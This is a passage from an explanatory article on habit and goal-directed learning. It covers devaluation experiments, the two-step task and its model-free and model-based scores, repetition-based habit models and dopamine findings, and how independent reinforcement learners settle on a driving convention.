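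Poor knowledge of outcomes is harder to rule out. Rafei and colleagues tested volunteers' knowledge of the outcomes before and after six days of practice, and the share of correct answers fell from 93% to 79%. People who knew less distinguished less between valued and devalued outcomes, even though everyone had corrected their mistakes before the test. Rafei and colleagues argue that many apparent slips are goal-directed behaviour based on wrong beliefs about the outcomes. They also suggest that forgetting outcomes may be a natural part of forming a habit. If so, experimenters who exclude everyone with poor knowledge could be removing the people with the strongest habits.

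### Answering before there is time to plan

Another possibility is that people do form habits in the laboratory but have time to override them. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick and colleagues, 2019) tested this by limiting the time people had to prepare a response. The 22 volunteers learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, close to the 40 they needed when they had hardly practised the old one.

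Next, the volunteers heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone, so the researchers controlled how long each person had to prepare. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people guessed. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during the four days of practice, and with more time they mostly pressed the newly correct one. This increase in old responses did not appear after minimal practice.

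Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a race between two processes. The old response is ready at a time $T_A$ after the symbol appears, and the new one at a time $T_B$, usually later, when it replaces the old one. Both times vary from trial to trial around an average. Someone who has to act at time $t$ therefore makes the old response if $t$ falls between them. Leaving aside guesses and lapses, the probability of this is

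$$P(T_A < t < T_B) = \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\right)\right]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each time, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Suppose the old response takes 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the new one takes 500, with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who must act at 400 milliseconds makes the old response 71% of the time, and someone who must act at 700 does so 2% of the time. If further practice cuts the average for the old response to 300, the figure at 400 milliseconds rises to 82%.

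A second group of 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials and made the old response more often than the four-day group when they had little time to respond. The model closely predicted this increase when only the speed of the old response changed. So longer practice may make a habit show more often by making it faster, without making it harder to override.

The swapped-key test requires people to replace one response with another, whereas devaluation requires them to withhold a response. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that de Wit's volunteers might have prepared the practised response without starting it. Rafei and colleagues compared the two tests by giving two groups the same six days of practice and the same time pressure, with 29 people facing devaluation and 28 facing swapped responses. In the swapped-response group, old responses fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest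 and the longest preparation times. The devaluation group correctly held back on about 83% of devalued trials even at the shortest times. After correcting for how often people responded overall, this group showed slightly more habit under time pressure, but the effect was much smaller than with swapped responses.

Time pressure therefore helps to reveal practised responses, mainly when people must switch to another response. It is still debatable whether these slips are habits. Eike Buabang and colleagues have proposed that a slip can be goal-directed if a hurried person pursues the right result using outdated knowledge of which key produces it. The swapped-key test doesn't rule this out, because it changes which response is correct but not the value of the outcome.

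Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people a task that builds up habitual sequences of actions while also requiring goal-directed responses, which sometimes match the sequence and sometimes conflict with it. They wanted to avoid scoring habit and planning as opposites, and this task let them measure both at the same time.

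Some of the better evidence for habits in people comes from behaviour they had practised long before the experiment. De Wit and colleagues describe a field study in which cinema-goers received stale popcorn. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, but not in a meeting room. Stale popcorn is no better in a cinema, so poor knowledge of the outcome would not easily explain why the place mattered. Habits like this may take much longer to form than most experiments last. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

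## What does the two-step task measure?

A devaluation test measures behaviour only after training has ended. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, also called the two-stage task, to measure model-free and model-based learning while they are happening.

### A win after a rare transition

On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. This choice leads to either a pink screen or a blue screen, each with two more options. Option A leads to the pink screen on 70% of trials and to the blue screen on the other 30%, while B does the reverse. The person then chooses an option on that screen and wins either some money or nothing. Each of the four final options has its own chance of paying, which drifts between 25% and 75% so that people have to keep learning.

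Daw and colleagues told their volunteers that the chances of winning would change but the links between first choices and screens would stay the same. They also knew that each first option led mainly to one screen, but the volunteers had to find out which.

The most informative trials are those on which someone wins after a rare transition. Suppose a woman chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen, picks an option there and wins. She had valued everything at 0.5, and she corrects half of each error, so the value of the winning blue option rises to 0.75.

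If she is a model-free learner who credits her first choice directly with the win, the value of A also rises to 0.75. B is still worth 0.5, so she favours A again. If she plans, she uses what she knows about the screens:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575 \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

She now favours B, the option she didn't just choose, because it is more likely to lead back to the blue screen. The two kinds of learner also differ after a rare transition with no reward, but they agree after common transitions.

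| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats first choice |

These are tendencies, since both learners choose with some randomness and remember earlier trials too.

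### From choices to a score

The simplest analysis looks at how often people repeat, or "stay" with, their first choice in each of the four cases. Researchers usually fit a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{stay})}{1-P(\text{stay})} = b_0 + b_R R + b_T T + b_{RT} RT$$

Here $R$ is 1 after a win and $-1$ otherwise, and $T$ is 1 after a common transition and $-1$ after a rare one. A model-free learner produces a positive $b_R$, because winning makes it stay whether the transition was common or rare. A planner produces a positive $b_{RT}$, because $RT$ is 1 in the two cases where a planner stays and $-1$ in the two where it switches. The constant $b_0$ captures a general tendency to repeat choices.

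Daw and colleagues' 17 volunteers each played 201 trials. As a group, they clearly showed both effects. Individually, 14 showed a reliable effect of winning, 10 showed the planner's pattern, and 7 showed both.

This analysis uses only the previous trial. To use the whole sequence of choices, Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model, which calculates a planned and a model-free value for each first choice and mixes them:

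$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{MB}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. The median volunteer had a $w$ of 0.39, and half fell between 0.29 and 0.59. In the example above, a woman with a $w$ of 0.39 would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, so she would lean towards A. She would favour B only if her $w$ were above about 0.71.

The parameter $\lambda$ in the model-free part of the hybrid sets how much the final win directly changes the value of the first choice. When $\lambda$ is 0, the learner updates that value using only the value it already held for the option it picked on the coloured screen. A win then affects the first choice only on a later visit, as in the slow bootstrapping of the rat with the lever. The median $\lambda$ was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

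The hybrid fitted the choices better overall than planning or model-free learning alone. But since $w$ measures only the balance between the two, a low value could mean strong model-free learning or weak planning. Some researchers therefore estimate the strength of each separately by multiplying $w$ and $1-w$ by $\beta$, the parameter that sets how closely a person's first choices follow the values of the options.

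### Do the scores agree with devaluation tests?

If the two-step task separates goal-directed people from habitual ones, its scores should predict who stops working for a devalued reward. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) tested this with 18 men in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*. In the devaluation task, the men chose between pictures to earn sips of tomato juice or chocolate milk, then ate tomato soup or chocolate pudding until they refused more. They also completed 201 trials of the two-step task.

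Among the 13 men with usable data from both tasks, those who planned more also cut back more on the devalued drink. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that both tasks ranked the men identically. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The effect of winning, which is supposed to indicate model-free learning, had no detectable relation to how much they cut back.

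In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) combined both tests in one online experiment with 90 people. Participants alternated between two versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent per choice. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would be worthless. They then played 20 more trials without seeing any results. Someone acting for the money should have stopped paying to play for the worthless coins.

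Most people either stopped completely or carried on as before, and those who had planned more during learning were more likely to stop. The half of the group who were less sensitive to devaluation had shown no sign of planning. When Gillan and colleagues gave everyone four seconds to grab coins from the screen, people took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. How well they discriminated was not significantly related to whether they had stopped playing, so those who carried on did not simply still want the worthless coins.

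The colour of the screen's border showed which coins were on offer, so people in this experiment could have stopped without using anything they had learned from their choices. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people, in which gold coins lay behind one second-stage screen and silver coins behind the other. People had to choose, and to avoid the worthless coins they had to know which first choice usually led to them. Planning again predicted who changed their behaviour.

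In both experiments, the model-free score did not predict persistence. Sjoerds and colleagues found the same when they gave 28 people the two-step task and the slips-of-action task. After they excluded three people who had responded more or less at random, sensitivity to devaluation had a correlation of 0.43 with the strength of planning, 0.17 with the strength of model-free learning, and 0.29 with the weight $w$. The last two correlations were not significant.

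Sjoerds and colleagues' detailed results weaken the case further. People who planned more responded better for outcomes that were still valuable, but did not make significantly fewer slips for devalued ones. People with better visual short-term memory also scored higher on both tasks, which may explain part of the link between them. The two tests therefore seem to have something related to planning in common, but the overlap in this study was small.

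Gillan and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the model-free score predicts nothing. Habits may be everyone's default, with people differing mainly in how well they override them by planning. Or model-free learning may be unrelated to how readily people form habits. Habits should strengthen with practice, so more training ought to help decide. But *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the task changed the balance little. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because Daw and colleagues had expected the constantly drifting rewards to keep the balance steady.

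### Looking like a planner without planning

The planning score also has problems. Planning brings no extra reward on the original task, so researchers who want to train animals on it have looked for versions that reward planning better. Akam and colleagues simulated a version with a single option on each coloured screen. Common transitions happen 80% of the time. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap from time to time.

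A purely model-free program playing this version showed the planner's pattern, although it ignored the transitions entirely. The pattern came from the values it had learned before each trial. The program gets a rare transition and then wins on only 4% of trials (0.2 × 0.2) when it makes the better first choice, but on 16% (0.2 × 0.8) when it makes the worse one. A win after a rare transition therefore usually follows a poor choice, and the program tends to make poor choices when it values the two options about equally. Because it then has little preference for its last choice, it is less likely to repeat it.

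Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by adding a term to the regression for whether the first choice had been the better one. On the original task, the effect was so small that they did not think it cast doubt on the earlier human studies. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also showed that fairly small changes to the design can make a model-free program look like a planner.

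The correction doesn't work for a learner that has found a shortcut. Suppose a program treats the last trial's screen and outcome as a cue. Through model-free learning, it comes to choose B after a win on the blue screen and A after a loss there, and the reverse for the pink screen. If it chooses A, lands on blue by a rare transition and wins, it will choose B next, as a planner would, but without working out where B leads. It is following a fixed response to a cue, which is close to what psychologists mean by a habit.

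Analysing the influence of earlier trials can distinguish this program from a planner, because its next choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choices also reflect earlier wins and losses. Akam and colleagues' other program is harder to distinguish. It treats the world as always being in one of two hidden conditions, with either the pink or the blue screen giving more rewards, and updates its estimate of which one holds after every result. It then chooses A or B by a fixed rule. Even when the analysis goes several trials back, its choices look very similar to a planner's, and only a comparison of how well the full models fit the data could tell them apart.

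These simulations show that such rules could work, but not that people use them. On the original task, the program that used the last result as a cue showed only a weak planning pattern, and volunteers who know the structure in advance have little need for such a rule. Animals that have played for thousands of trials have ample opportunity to find one. Akam and colleagues also think that such rules may explain why people who practise the original task extensively can come to make planner-like choices automatically. Neural networks can learn to solve the task after purely model-free training, so a planner's pattern of choices can't show how a learner was trained.

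### Looking model-free because of a wrong model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare also raised the opposite problem, that a planner who misunderstands the task can look partly model-free. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recount coming to suspect this while studying habits with a two-stage task. Rewards had negative effects on their volunteers' choices that neither kind of learning could explain, and they concluded that the volunteers had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story to reduce confusion, the signs of model-free learning also disappeared.

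Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in the poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, report results from 45 people on versions of the task with stories that explain the rare transitions, which standard instructions present only as probabilities. In one story, players travel by magic carpet to one of two mountains, where genies in lamps may pay a gold coin for a song. Another story involves spaceships. The median $w$ was 0.76 with the magic carpet and 0.79 with the spaceship, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people.

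Winning still had some effect on choices in the spaceship version. But Feher da Silva and Hare found that this effect was about as strong when the next trial showed different first-stage pictures with the same meaning. A learner that only credited one picture with a win should not have transferred that credit to another.

They also simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the task. After seeing a result, one kind corrected 80% of its error if the transition had been common, but only 20% if it had been rare. A person who dismissed rare transitions as accidents might well learn this way.

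Suppose such a planner values all the final options at 0.5 and chooses A. A win on the pink screen raises the value of the option chosen there to 0.9, which gives A an advantage over B of $0.4 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.16$. A win on the blue screen, after a rare transition, raises the value only to 0.6, which gives B an advantage of 0.04. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, winning favours A by 0.06, and losing counts against A by the same amount. The standard analysis treats this average effect of winning as model-free learning, although the learner only plans. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated planners looked like hybrids both in the regression and in fits of the hybrid model.

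The 2020 paper *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* combined new experiments with simulations and a reanalysis of older data. It argues that people often have wrong models of the task, and that researchers can easily misclassify these people as using a mixture of model-based planning and model-free learning.

The strong version of this claim, that people with good instructions hardly use model-free learning, has not held up so well. A later experiment repeated the magic-carpet version with 59 people and again found a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Planning was weaker than in the original, and excluding everyone who failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference. This doesn't rule out Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation, because people can pass a short questionnaire and still hold a slightly wrong model of the task. But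 the explanation becomes very hard to test if every remaining effect of winning can be attributed to an undetected misunderstanding.

The more modest claim that instructions matter a great deal has better support. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, concluded that planning in people depends mainly on explicit knowledge of how the task works. Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?* reports that only a small minority of their roughly 200 volunteers, who included patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, became planners through experience alone. After three sessions, the researchers explained the task to one group but not the other.

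However, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs in people's mouse movements that they knew the task's structure even when they didn't use it to choose. A low planning score can therefore come from someone who doesn't understand the task or from someone who understands it but doesn't bother to plan.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

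Researchers still use the task and still distinguish the two strategies. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn when to plan, and found that the demands of the environment guide how much they rely on each strategy. Miranda and colleagues (2026) also looked for separate model-based and model-free signals in recordings from macaques.

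Psychiatric researchers also use the task, mainly for its planning score. In 2025, *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* used data from five samples of people whose planning had been measured with versions of the task. Measuring planning with the task is easier to defend than measuring habit with it, because the planning score has at least predicted behaviour after devaluation in several studies. Comparing groups is still risky if one group finds the instructions harder to follow, since its members could score low without being less inclined to plan.

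A person's score is also uncertain because it is estimated from a couple of hundred noisy choices. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tried to make it more stable by analysing how quickly people respond as well as what they choose. This could help, but we still couldn't tell from the score whether its model-free part comes from cached values or from a planner with the wrong model.

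## Are habits model-free learning at all?

The model-free score on the two-step task did not predict who would keep working for a devalued reward. The task may measure model-free learning badly, or habits may not be model-free learning.

The case for equating habits with model-free learning rests mainly on outcome devaluation, since a well-trained rat and a learner with cached values both keep pressing a lever for food that has lost its value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, adds that both reflect past rewards instead of current goals. Both are also learned from one's own actions, unlike classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event follows another.

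Other tests fit the model-free account less well. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, point out that habitual animals also keep responding after contingency degradation, when pellets arrive whether or not they press, and in omission training, when pressing prevents a pellet from arriving. A model-free learner should adjust quickly in both cases because it experiences the new results directly. Suppose its cached values are 1 for pressing and 0 for resting, and its learning rate is 0.1. In omission training, each press brings nothing and each rest brings a pellet. After seven presses and seven rests, pressing is worth 0.48 and resting 0.52, so the learner prefers to rest.

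Pauli and colleagues describe ways to repair the theory. One is to let the learning rate fall as an animal gets used to stable rewards. A well-trained rat might then have a rate of 0.01 and need 69 presses and 69 rests before it changed its preference. But if the learning rate can vary this freely, model-free learning can fit almost any speed of adjustment, so slow adjustment is weak evidence for it. Another repair adds a process that strengthens a response whenever the animal repeats it.

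### Habits that ignore reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, go further and remove reward from habit learning altogether. Their idea goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who distinguished the law of effect, by which the results of a response strengthen or weaken it, from the law of exercise, by which mere repetition strengthens it. In their model, each action has a habit strength $H(s,a)$ in each situation, which changes after every choice:

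$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\left[c(a) - H(s,a)\right]$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, and $\alpha_H$ is the learning rate. The model-free rule for a single step has the same form, with the reward $r$ in place of $c(a)$. So when a rat presses and gets a bad pellet, the cached value of pressing falls but the habit strength rises, for example from 0.80 to 0.82 if the learning rate is 0.1.

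An animal with only this rule would never learn to seek food, because it would repeat whatever it had happened to do. The model therefore includes a goal-directed system that chooses by expected reward, and the two systems share control. The habit system learns from every action, whichever system chose it, so an action the animal first takes for its outcome can become a habit. Model-based and model-free learning both estimate reward, so both could belong to the goal-directed system. This would explain why researchers find signals of both in the same parts of the brain.

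In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated how control passes between the habit system and the goal-directed system. Action A produced a reward with probability 0.5 and action B never did, until the probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system began to favour B much later, once the simulated animal had been choosing it consistently. The goal-directed system's share of control fell as the habit grew and rose again after the swap.

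The simulations in *Habits without values* reproduced insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation, as well as the effect of the reward schedule on how fast habits form. They also reproduced perseveration, which cached values alone don't explain. Perseveration is the tendency to repeat recent choices whatever their results, and the constant $b_0$ captures it in the analysis of the two-step task.

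Habits form slowly in this model. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, note that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig used learning rates of around 0.001 and needed about 6,000 trials to reach full habit strength. At that rate, the habit strength of an action that an animal takes every time reaches 0.63 after 1,000 repetitions and 0.998 after 6,000.

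However, human experiments are a problem for this theory too. De Wit's Amsterdam volunteers averaged well over 6,000 presses over three days and were still ready to stop. Either their goal-directed systems outweighed a strong habit, or repetition in a laboratory builds habits more slowly than the rule implies.

*Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) provides some support from outside the laboratory. The researchers attached motion sensors to the toothbrushes of 40 people in one study and 79 in another, and encouraged them to brush twice a day for about three weeks. They calculated each person's habit strength with a similar rule, which counts repetitions and ignores rewards. This number predicted later brushing better than people's own reports of their habits in both studies, and better than the frequency of past brushing in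 the larger one. But the researchers did not test a rule based on reward, and people who value clean teeth will also brush more often.

### Dopamine and repeated mistakes

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported more direct evidence for repetition learning in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high, and measured dopamine in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. Dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and barely responded to reward.

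They argue that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the term $c(a) - H(s,a)$ in the habit rule. The error is large when an animal does something it rarely does in that situation, and shrinks as the action becomes predictable. The dopamine response did shrink as the mice learned. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same response to the same sound the time before, and it grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

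Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice made certain choices. The mice gradually came to favour the side they had been choosing when stimulated. The stimulation had no effect on the choice in progress, so it seems to have taught the mice to repeat an action without directly causing it. Switching off the region's output neurons made no significant difference early in training, but increasingly affected choices once the mice were choosing correctly over 65% of the time.

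In the accompanying simulations, a learner with only the action signal stayed at chance. A learner with both signals learned faster than one with only the reward signal. This is good evidence that the brain has a teaching signal for repetition, although the researchers leave to future work how much it contributes to habits. Dopamine in the same region also responds to threats.

Dopamine may carry other prediction errors too. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. So a dopamine response during learning doesn't by itself show that an animal is updating cached values.

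In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) looked for model-free learning in the mistakes of 594 participants across seven datasets. In most of the datasets, people learned which of three keys was correct for each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. They could hold a few answers in working memory, the short-term store for information in use, but with six pictures they had to rely more on a slower process.

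Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns from reward should avoid the wrong key they have tried more often, and people did this when there were few pictures. In six-picture blocks, people in four of the five datasets that had them were about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to press the other wrong key. Late in learning, people in two datasets repeated old mistakes more often than they pressed the other wrong key.

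Models that combined working memory with model-free learning could not reproduce this pattern, but one that combined working memory with repetition learning could, and it fitted best in all the datasets. Suppose each key starts at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1. A wrong press lowers that key's value to 0.30 in a model-free learner, but raises its strength to 0.40 in the slow repetition process of Collins's model. Working memory still steers people towards correct keys often enough that repetition mostly strengthens the right ones. Collins showed in a simpler simulated task that the result can look just like learning from reward.

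Collins does not rule out some model-free learning. A model with all three processes also reproduced the mistakes, although it did not fit better. Each picture appeared only 10 to 15 times in a block, and nobody devalued an outcome, so the data don't show whether the slow process produces lasting habits.

### Habits as stored sequences

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that habits are sequences of actions that practice has joined into units. A planner chooses a whole sequence for its expected result, and each action then leads to the next without a fresh evaluation. The woman in the first section may have had a good reason to start driving when she set out for her friend's house, and a practised sequence may then have carried her through the turn to the office. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, a later statement of the theory, the planner and habits work together rather than compete,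 and stored sequences execute what the planner selects.

Action sequences can also look like model-free learning on the two-step task. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at the blue screen after a rare transition, presses left and wins. If she stores "A, then left" as a unit and repeats it, she stays with A, just as a model-free learner would. But unlike a model-free learner, she should tend to press left again even if A leads to the pink screen this time, where left is a different option.

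Two experiments designed to separate the explanations found evidence for both. Past rewards affected people's choices in a way that stored sequences could not explain, but people also planned with whole sequences. These findings are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Collins's results, though people may well learn differently in tasks with several steps.

The theory explains a slip partway through a routine better than it explains why a rat keeps returning to a lever after it stops wanting the food. A planner should not start a sequence that it predicts will end in an unwanted pellet. If the rat keeps returning, the planner must have failed to update the value of the sequence or must be choosing it for some other reason.

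Stored sequences also reduce the computation needed for planning. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, simulated a planner that built target shapes from blocks, and added a memory that learned which sequences of moves the planner tended to produce. When three of a shape's four blocks always went together, the planner could solve the puzzle in two steps instead of four. When given less time to search, it did better than an ordinary planner on such shapes, but no better on shapes without a recurring sequence. It also favoured its usual order of moves when other orders would have worked equally well.

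### One principle behind both systems

Other theorists try to derive the habitual and goal-directed systems from one principle. The simulated agent of Moskovitz and colleagues, with its simple default policy and a more complex policy that can override it, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\left[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $\pi$ the complex policy and $\pi_0$ the default. $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complex the default is, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ how far the complex policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ how much both count against reward. Moskovitz and colleagues call this the minimum description length principle, because it favours the shortest adequate description of the agent's behaviour.

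Suppose a driver's default takes the office road nine times in ten, and on Saturday her complex policy would take her friend's road nine times in ten. The departure is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{9} = 1.76$. The override raises her chance of taking her friend's road by 0.8, so if $\lambda$ is 1, this override is better than following the default only if that road is worth more than about 2.2 above the office road.

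The reward term contains only the complex policy, so the default policy learns from reward indirectly, by becoming a simple summary of what the complex policy does. In a simulation of the Stroop task, in which people must sometimes name a word's ink colour instead of reading the word, the default policy learned only to read words, the more frequent task in training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), which presents an earlier version of the theory, links this kind of learning to models in which habits come from practice and not from reward.

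The agent in *Active inference and learning* similarly learns habits from its own behaviour. It starts out unsure which of two conditions holds in a maze, so it checks a cue before collecting its reward. The condition then stays the same for 64 trials, and the agent acquires a habit of checking the cue even though the cue no longer provides new information.

Zhang and colleagues' 2024 model has no arbiter to decide which system is in control. Instead, a preference for each action builds up until one reaches a threshold. Habits give an action a head start, while current goals determine how fast its preference grows. The simulated rats became insensitive to devaluation after roughly 170 training trials, but stayed sensitive when they worked for two foods, because each response then reached only about half its full habit strength. Zhang and colleagues calculated the head start from repetition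 but expect cached values to work too. The model's success is therefore evidence about how habits and goals combine, but it doesn't settle what a habit stores.

Some theorists still base their accounts of habit on reward. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, from June 2026, tries to explain both habits and the influence of reward-related cues on actions with one reinforcement learning model.

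### What does a habit store?

A habit could therefore be a cached value, an action strengthened by repetition, or a stored sequence of actions. All three can make someone keep doing something after they no longer want its outcome, but the three mechanisms respond differently when rewards change.

| What changes | Cached value | Strengthened repetition | Stored sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome becomes unwanted while the learner is away | Persists until the learner has acted and met the bad outcome, usually several times | Persists through bad outcomes, until another process makes the learner act differently | The planner can stop choosing the sequence at once, but the learner may finish one already under way |
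| The action stops paying | Weakens with each unrewarded attempt | Strengthens with each attempt | The planner drops the sequence or breaks it up |
| The action pays twice as much as before | Grows stronger | Does not change, unless the learner acts more often | The planner chooses the sequence more often |

Suppose a country switches overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. On the first morning, a driver might drift to the left for any of three reasons. If she has a cached value for keeping left, each near miss lowers it. If she has a repetition habit, near misses don't weaken it directly, and it fades only as she makes herself keep right. If she has a stored sequence, she may keep right easily on the open road but drift left when she begins a practised manoeuvre, such as pulling out of her own street.

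## How can learners that do not plan settle on a convention?

When a country switches sides, its drivers have a new rule to learn. Where there is no rule yet, a model-free driver can learn only from the results of her own choices, as can the other drivers. The simplest case is the two-driver game from the first section, in which both drivers get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't.

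### Two drivers without a rule

Suppose two drivers meet on the same road every morning. Each has a cached value for keeping left and another for keeping right. All four values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each driver takes the side with the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. Neither driver stores anything about the other. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) call such agents independent learners.

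On the first morning, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. If they choose different sides, each gets 0, as expected, so no value changes and they toss again the next day. The chance that they choose different sides on all of the first five mornings is 1 in 32. Eventually both choose the same side, say the left. The value of left then rises to 0.5 for both drivers while the value of right stays at 0, so both keep left the next morning. The value of left climbs to 0.75 and then to 0.875, and neither driver has a reason to try the right. If they had first matched on the right, they would have settled on the right in the same way.

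This arrangement can survive a mistake. If one driver drifts to the right on the fourth morning, she gets 0 and her value for right stays at 0. The other driver's value for left falls from 0.875 to 0.44, still higher than his value for right. Both keep left on the fifth morning, and his value recovers to 0.72.

Drivers who arrive with different experience can get stuck. Suppose one values left at 0.6 and right at 0.5, and the other has these values reversed. They choose different sides and get nothing, so the value each gives to the side they chose falls to 0.3. Each now prefers the other side, so both switch and again end up on different sides. They will keep switching at the same time forever unless one of them occasionally chooses at random.

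Too much randomness prevents a convention from forming at all. Recall that when the other driver keeps left with probability $p$, the two sides earn $p$ and $1-p$ on average. A driver who corrects her values slowly ends up with estimates close to these averages, although she never estimates $p$ itself. Under the choice rule from the second section, where $\beta$ sets how closely she follows her values, she then keeps left with probability

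$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2p-1)}}$$

If $p$ is exactly 0.5, so is $q$, and the even split can continue. But suppose $\beta = 4$ and the other driver happens to drift to $p = 0.55$. She moves to $q = 0.60$, he responds by moving to $p = 0.69$, and the bias keeps growing until both keep left about 98% of the time. If $\beta = 1$, she moves only to $q = 0.525$, he moves back even closer to 0.5, and the bias shrinks away. Each response multiplies a small bias by $\beta/2$, so the even split is unstable only when $\beta$ is above 2.

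Claus and Boutilier describe the extreme case, in which two learners always choose at random. In a game that gives a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, each learner comes to value both actions at 5. Any small preference that remains is due to chance, so the two learners may prefer different actions.

### What has been proved, and where it fails

When Claus and Boutilier instead made their learners increasingly likely to choose the action they valued most, pairs coordinated well within 50 rounds. Across 100 trials, they reached each of the two solutions about half the time. A learner that recorded the value of each combination of actions and counted its partner's past actions did only slightly better. It had more information, but it chose actions by averaging those values over its partner's likely behaviour, which gave nearly the same number that the independent learner had stored directly.

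Claus and Boutilier also state that in games where all the agents receive the same reward, independent learners will almost surely end up playing a Nash equilibrium if they meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions on learning rates and exploration, even as the chance of choosing an action that looks inferior falls towards zero. Outside an equilibrium, at least one agent could do better by changing its own action, and it will eventually discover this. Leaving an equilibrium takes several exploratory moves close together, which become rarer as exploration fades. Fading exploration would also make a pair slow to leave a convention that no longer gave good rewards.

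Their argument for this result is informal, and later work is more cautious. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that researchers have shown fully independent Q-learning to reach Nash equilibria only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, or where both players receive the same payoff. The two-driver game is of the second kind. A road with forty drivers fits neither kind, and neither does Köster and colleagues' berry-planting simulation.

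Learners can also settle on a poor equilibrium. In one of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents each have three actions. Matching on the first or the third gives 10, matching on the second gives 2, and pairing the first with the third brings a penalty. All other pairings give 0. If the penalty is 100 and both agents are still choosing at random, the first and third actions bring an average of $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$, and the second brings 0.67. Both agents therefore move to the second action and stay there. The second action looks best at the start whenever the penalty is above 8. Lewis's example with a payoff of $-26$ had the same structure, but his people could see the better solution and were afraid to try it, whereas these learners abandon it because it went badly while their partner was still experimenting.

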